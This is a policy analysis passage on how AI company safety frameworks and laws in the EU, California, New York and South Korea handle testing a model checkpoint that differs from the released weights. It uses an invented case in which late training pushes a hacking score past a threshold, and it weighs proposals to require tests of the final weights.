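OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document to meet legal requirements. *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 19 December 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to set out a plan for complying with California's law. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic sorts models into tiers by their abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and by the risk of sabotage or loss of control. California requires such a framework to explain how the company decides that it has substantially modified a model.

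OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, covers both California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Covered models go through automated tests before deployment. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report to regulators if its grounds for accepting the risk have been "materially undermined", for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

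OpenAI's framework would give the invented company little guidance. OpenAI promises to test before deployment but doesn't specify which version, and the lighter tests are optional. The document also never uses the phrase "substantially modified", although it is OpenAI's framework under the Californian law. The closest it comes to a criterion is the rule on updating reports, which OpenAI applies only to models subject to European law. A reader in California can't tell how much late training would lead OpenAI to publish a new report.

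OpenAI's clearest wording about the release candidate is in its Preparedness Framework. The document it wrote for regulators is vaguer, which matters because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes to comply with state law, but probably not for departing from a separate voluntary policy.

### The fixed intervals in older policies

Early versions of these policies had numerical rules for how often to test. The rules were mostly based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods.

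| Policy | When the company was to test again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, beta version, December 2023 | Whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major breakthrough in methods |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0, May 2024 | After every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim |
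| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | When a model was notably more capable (equivalent to a fourfold increase), or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |

OpenAI released o1 while the beta version of its framework was in force. The 2025 replacement and Google DeepMind's current framework have no such number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measured fine-tuning in calendar time because the company had no better way to estimate its effect. Anthropic's current interval of three to six months applies to reports on its models in general.

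None of the old intervals would have required another test in the invented case. Two weeks is only about 15% of a three-month interval and 8% of a six-month one. If the last two weeks added 5% to the training compute, the total would be far short of doubling. The intervals were meant to stop a company from training for too long without tests, and they did little about the gap between the last test and the release.

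They could at least be checked, because an auditor with the training records could see whether compute had doubled since the last test. It is much harder to show that a company wrongly judged a change immaterial, especially if the company never ran the test that would prove it.

### The European Union

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate the model, attack it to find its faults, and assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by the earlier date.

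Article 55 doesn't specify which version to evaluate. The Act's preamble calls for evaluations, particularly before the model first goes on the market. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes everything its developer does to it afterwards. Two more weeks of training therefore don't legally create a new model, and the duty to assess the model continues throughout.

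The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer has to complete a full risk assessment at least before it puts the model on the market. It doesn't need to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It also has to run lighter tests at trigger points, which it chooses and justifies in its own framework. The trigger points can be based on time, computing power or the stage of development. The developer then explains to the Commission's AI Office, in a Model Report, why the remaining risk is acceptable.

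The code has a stricter rule for models already on the market. If the developer deliberately changes one in a way that materially undermines that explanation, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the changed version. Examples of such changes include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer. Changes in propensity can count as well as changes in ability, but OpenAI's list of examples doesn't include changes in propensity.

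The company in the invented case hasn't yet released its model, so it falls under the general duty to complete an assessment before release. It can use the results from 1 December only if they are still appropriate. That would be hard to defend for the hacking score, which was only 6 points below the threshold, because the model has since had two weeks of training on computer tasks. The company would probably have to repeat at least the automated hacking tests, and would then find that the model scores 51. It could more easily defend keeping the old virology result.

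A developer can do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. Broadly, the new model must score at most slightly higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, and it must have no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. The 2-point rise might count as minor, but the two weeks of training on computer tasks are a known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk.

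The code still doesn't require the tested and released files to match. A developer might run its last tests on 13 December, train for two more days and reasonably judge the results still appropriate. It could also set itself a stricter rule. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the code, that any company can use. The table of contents in an earlier copy lists sections on "Reassessment for material changes" and "Representative model evaluations".

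Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. Developers must keep technical documents that cover their adversarial testing and fine-tuning, so the AI Office could ask for the dates of both and compare them.

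### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

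According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must also summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, and their results.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law also doesn't specify which version the assessments must cover, or require new tests after a modification.

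The invented company must publish a report by 18 December because its model is new, so the meaning of "substantially modified" doesn't come up. The report can summarise the tests from 1 December. Presenting the 44 as the released model's score might violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company's safest course would be to name the checkpoint it tested and describe the later training. That would disclose the gap, but the company still wouldn't know about the 51.

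Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general will have to rely on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and suspicion. If a company kept training a model for two weeks after testing it, outsiders probably wouldn't notice unless an employee reported it.

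Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A company could be fined for breaking a promise to test its final weights, but probably not if it had only promised to test "as appropriate". GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws made those frameworks more binding but did not specify which version of a model a company should test.

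New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the wording of California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. The original text would have required large developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and would have barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

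The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it wouldn't apply to a release on 18 December 2026. If the company released the model two weeks later, it would also have to comply with New York's law, but could use much the same report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can make rules. It might use that power to define "substantial modification", which would be easier than passing another law.

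South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Like the European act, it does not specify which checkpoint they should test. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year.

### What counts as a modified model

Lawmakers and companies have different ways of deciding when a model has changed enough to matter. The European Commission uses computing power, but only when one company modifies another's model. The modifying company takes on a developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, that means more than 10²⁵.

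Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The extra training in *CyberFactory* roughly doubled a model's success rate on a hacking test, almost certainly with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Under the Commission's one-third limit, a company that did the same would not count as the developer of a new model.

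The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" applies to finished AI systems, mainly high-risk ones such as software for screening job applicants. It covers changes made after a system goes on the market that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. A developer can get planned changes approved in advance, much as makers of medical devices can in the United States. There is no equivalent for the general-purpose models these systems are built on.

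California's SB 53 also counts computing power, but uses it to decide which models the law covers. When checking whether a model passes the 10²⁶ limit, a developer has to include any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model pre-trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ calculations is below the limit, but another 0.7 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁶, and the law applies. Passing the limit this way does not require anyone to repeat a test.

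Google DeepMind and OpenAI look at ability instead, which is closer to what matters. But a company needs new test results to know whether ability has changed, and under both frameworks it decides whether new tests are necessary before it has those results. A rule like the one for American toys, which requires new tests after any change that could affect safety, would avoid this problem. No AI rule in the table works this way.

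| Group | Rule | What prompts a new assessment | Must the invented company repeat its hacking test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights required | None | – | – |
| Another version allowed, with reasons | EU Code of Practice | A trigger point, or a material change to the grounds for accepting the risk | Probably |
| Another version allowed, with reasons | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Probably, but OpenAI's own advisers decide |
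| Only a trigger for new tests or analysis | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A material gain that could undermine the earlier reasoning | Probably not, though it must compare the versions |
| Only a trigger for new tests or analysis | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The regular report, or a significantly more capable model | Not clearly |
| Only a trigger for new tests or analysis | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A material change in capability, for models under EU law | Not clearly |
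| Silent on the version | EU AI Act | A continuing duty to assess risk | Only by way of the code or an equivalent |
| Silent on the version | SB 53 | A substantial modification, which prompts a report | No, unless its own framework requires it |
| Silent on the version | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Silent on the version | South Korea's AI Basic Act | A continuing duty to assess risk | Not clearly |

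Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework belongs with the triggers, because SB 53 requires it to contain the company's criterion for a substantial modification.

### Proposals to require tests of the final weights

Several critics want developers to test what they release, though few have drafted a legal rule. A former technical employee of OpenAI said it was bad practice to release a different model from the one tested, and Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about o1. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for releasing the version they tested. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers only to disclose the difference between the tested and released models and estimate its size.

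California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the closest the United States came to a mandatory rule. Before releasing a very large model or putting it to commercial use, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill also covered fine-tuned copies, but its central duty was to assess "the covered model", so a developer could have argued that testing a late checkpoint was good enough.

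A strict rule would make the developer run every test on the final weights. A narrower rule would require only automated tests on the final weights, and let the developer keep older results from slow tests if it justified doing so. If the automated tests take four days, the narrower rule would delay the release in the invented case from 18 December to 22 December. The strict rule would also require a 35-day uplift study, which would delay the release until 22 January.

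A rule with no exceptions could make the delay worse, because every correction would restart the tests. For example, OpenAI's late repair of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on DNA screening would have invalidated all the earlier results. A developer that found a fault late might prefer to leave it in the model and rely on filters instead. A sensible rule would let the developer repair refusals and repeat only the tests the repair could affect.

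Opponents can also argue that retesting after small changes gains little. This is persuasive for tests of knowledge, since repeating a virology quiz after each small adjustment would seldom reveal anything, but much less so for tests of hacking, because late training can greatly affect hacking ability and an automated test takes only days.

Retesting can also cause false alarms, because an unchanged model that has to pass several small tests will often fail at least one. Developers would lose time investigating differences that don't exist, and regulators might start disregarding failures. A legal requirement would therefore need to specify a minimum test size as well as which version of the model to test.

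The most serious objection to a law that counts only results from the final weights is that a company under pressure could drop its earlier tests and learn about a dangerous ability after months of using the model internally. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI summarised METR's view that testing a fully trained model lets outsiders give only limited assurances about safety, and that testing during development may be important.

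In August, OpenAI also said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that its approach had to extend beyond the current Preparedness Framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. A legal rule limited to the final weights would not cover the first two stages.

This supports requiring both kinds of test. The European code already combines trigger points during development with a full assessment before release. The Commission could add a short requirement for automated tests on the final weights without weakening the rest. In the invented case, the tests would take four days, and the company would have to add the stronger safeguards before release.

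California would need to change more, because SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. The legislature could start by requiring companies to name the tested version in each transparency report, state whether its weights match the released model's, and describe any later training. A whistleblower or investigator could then check specific statements against the company's records.
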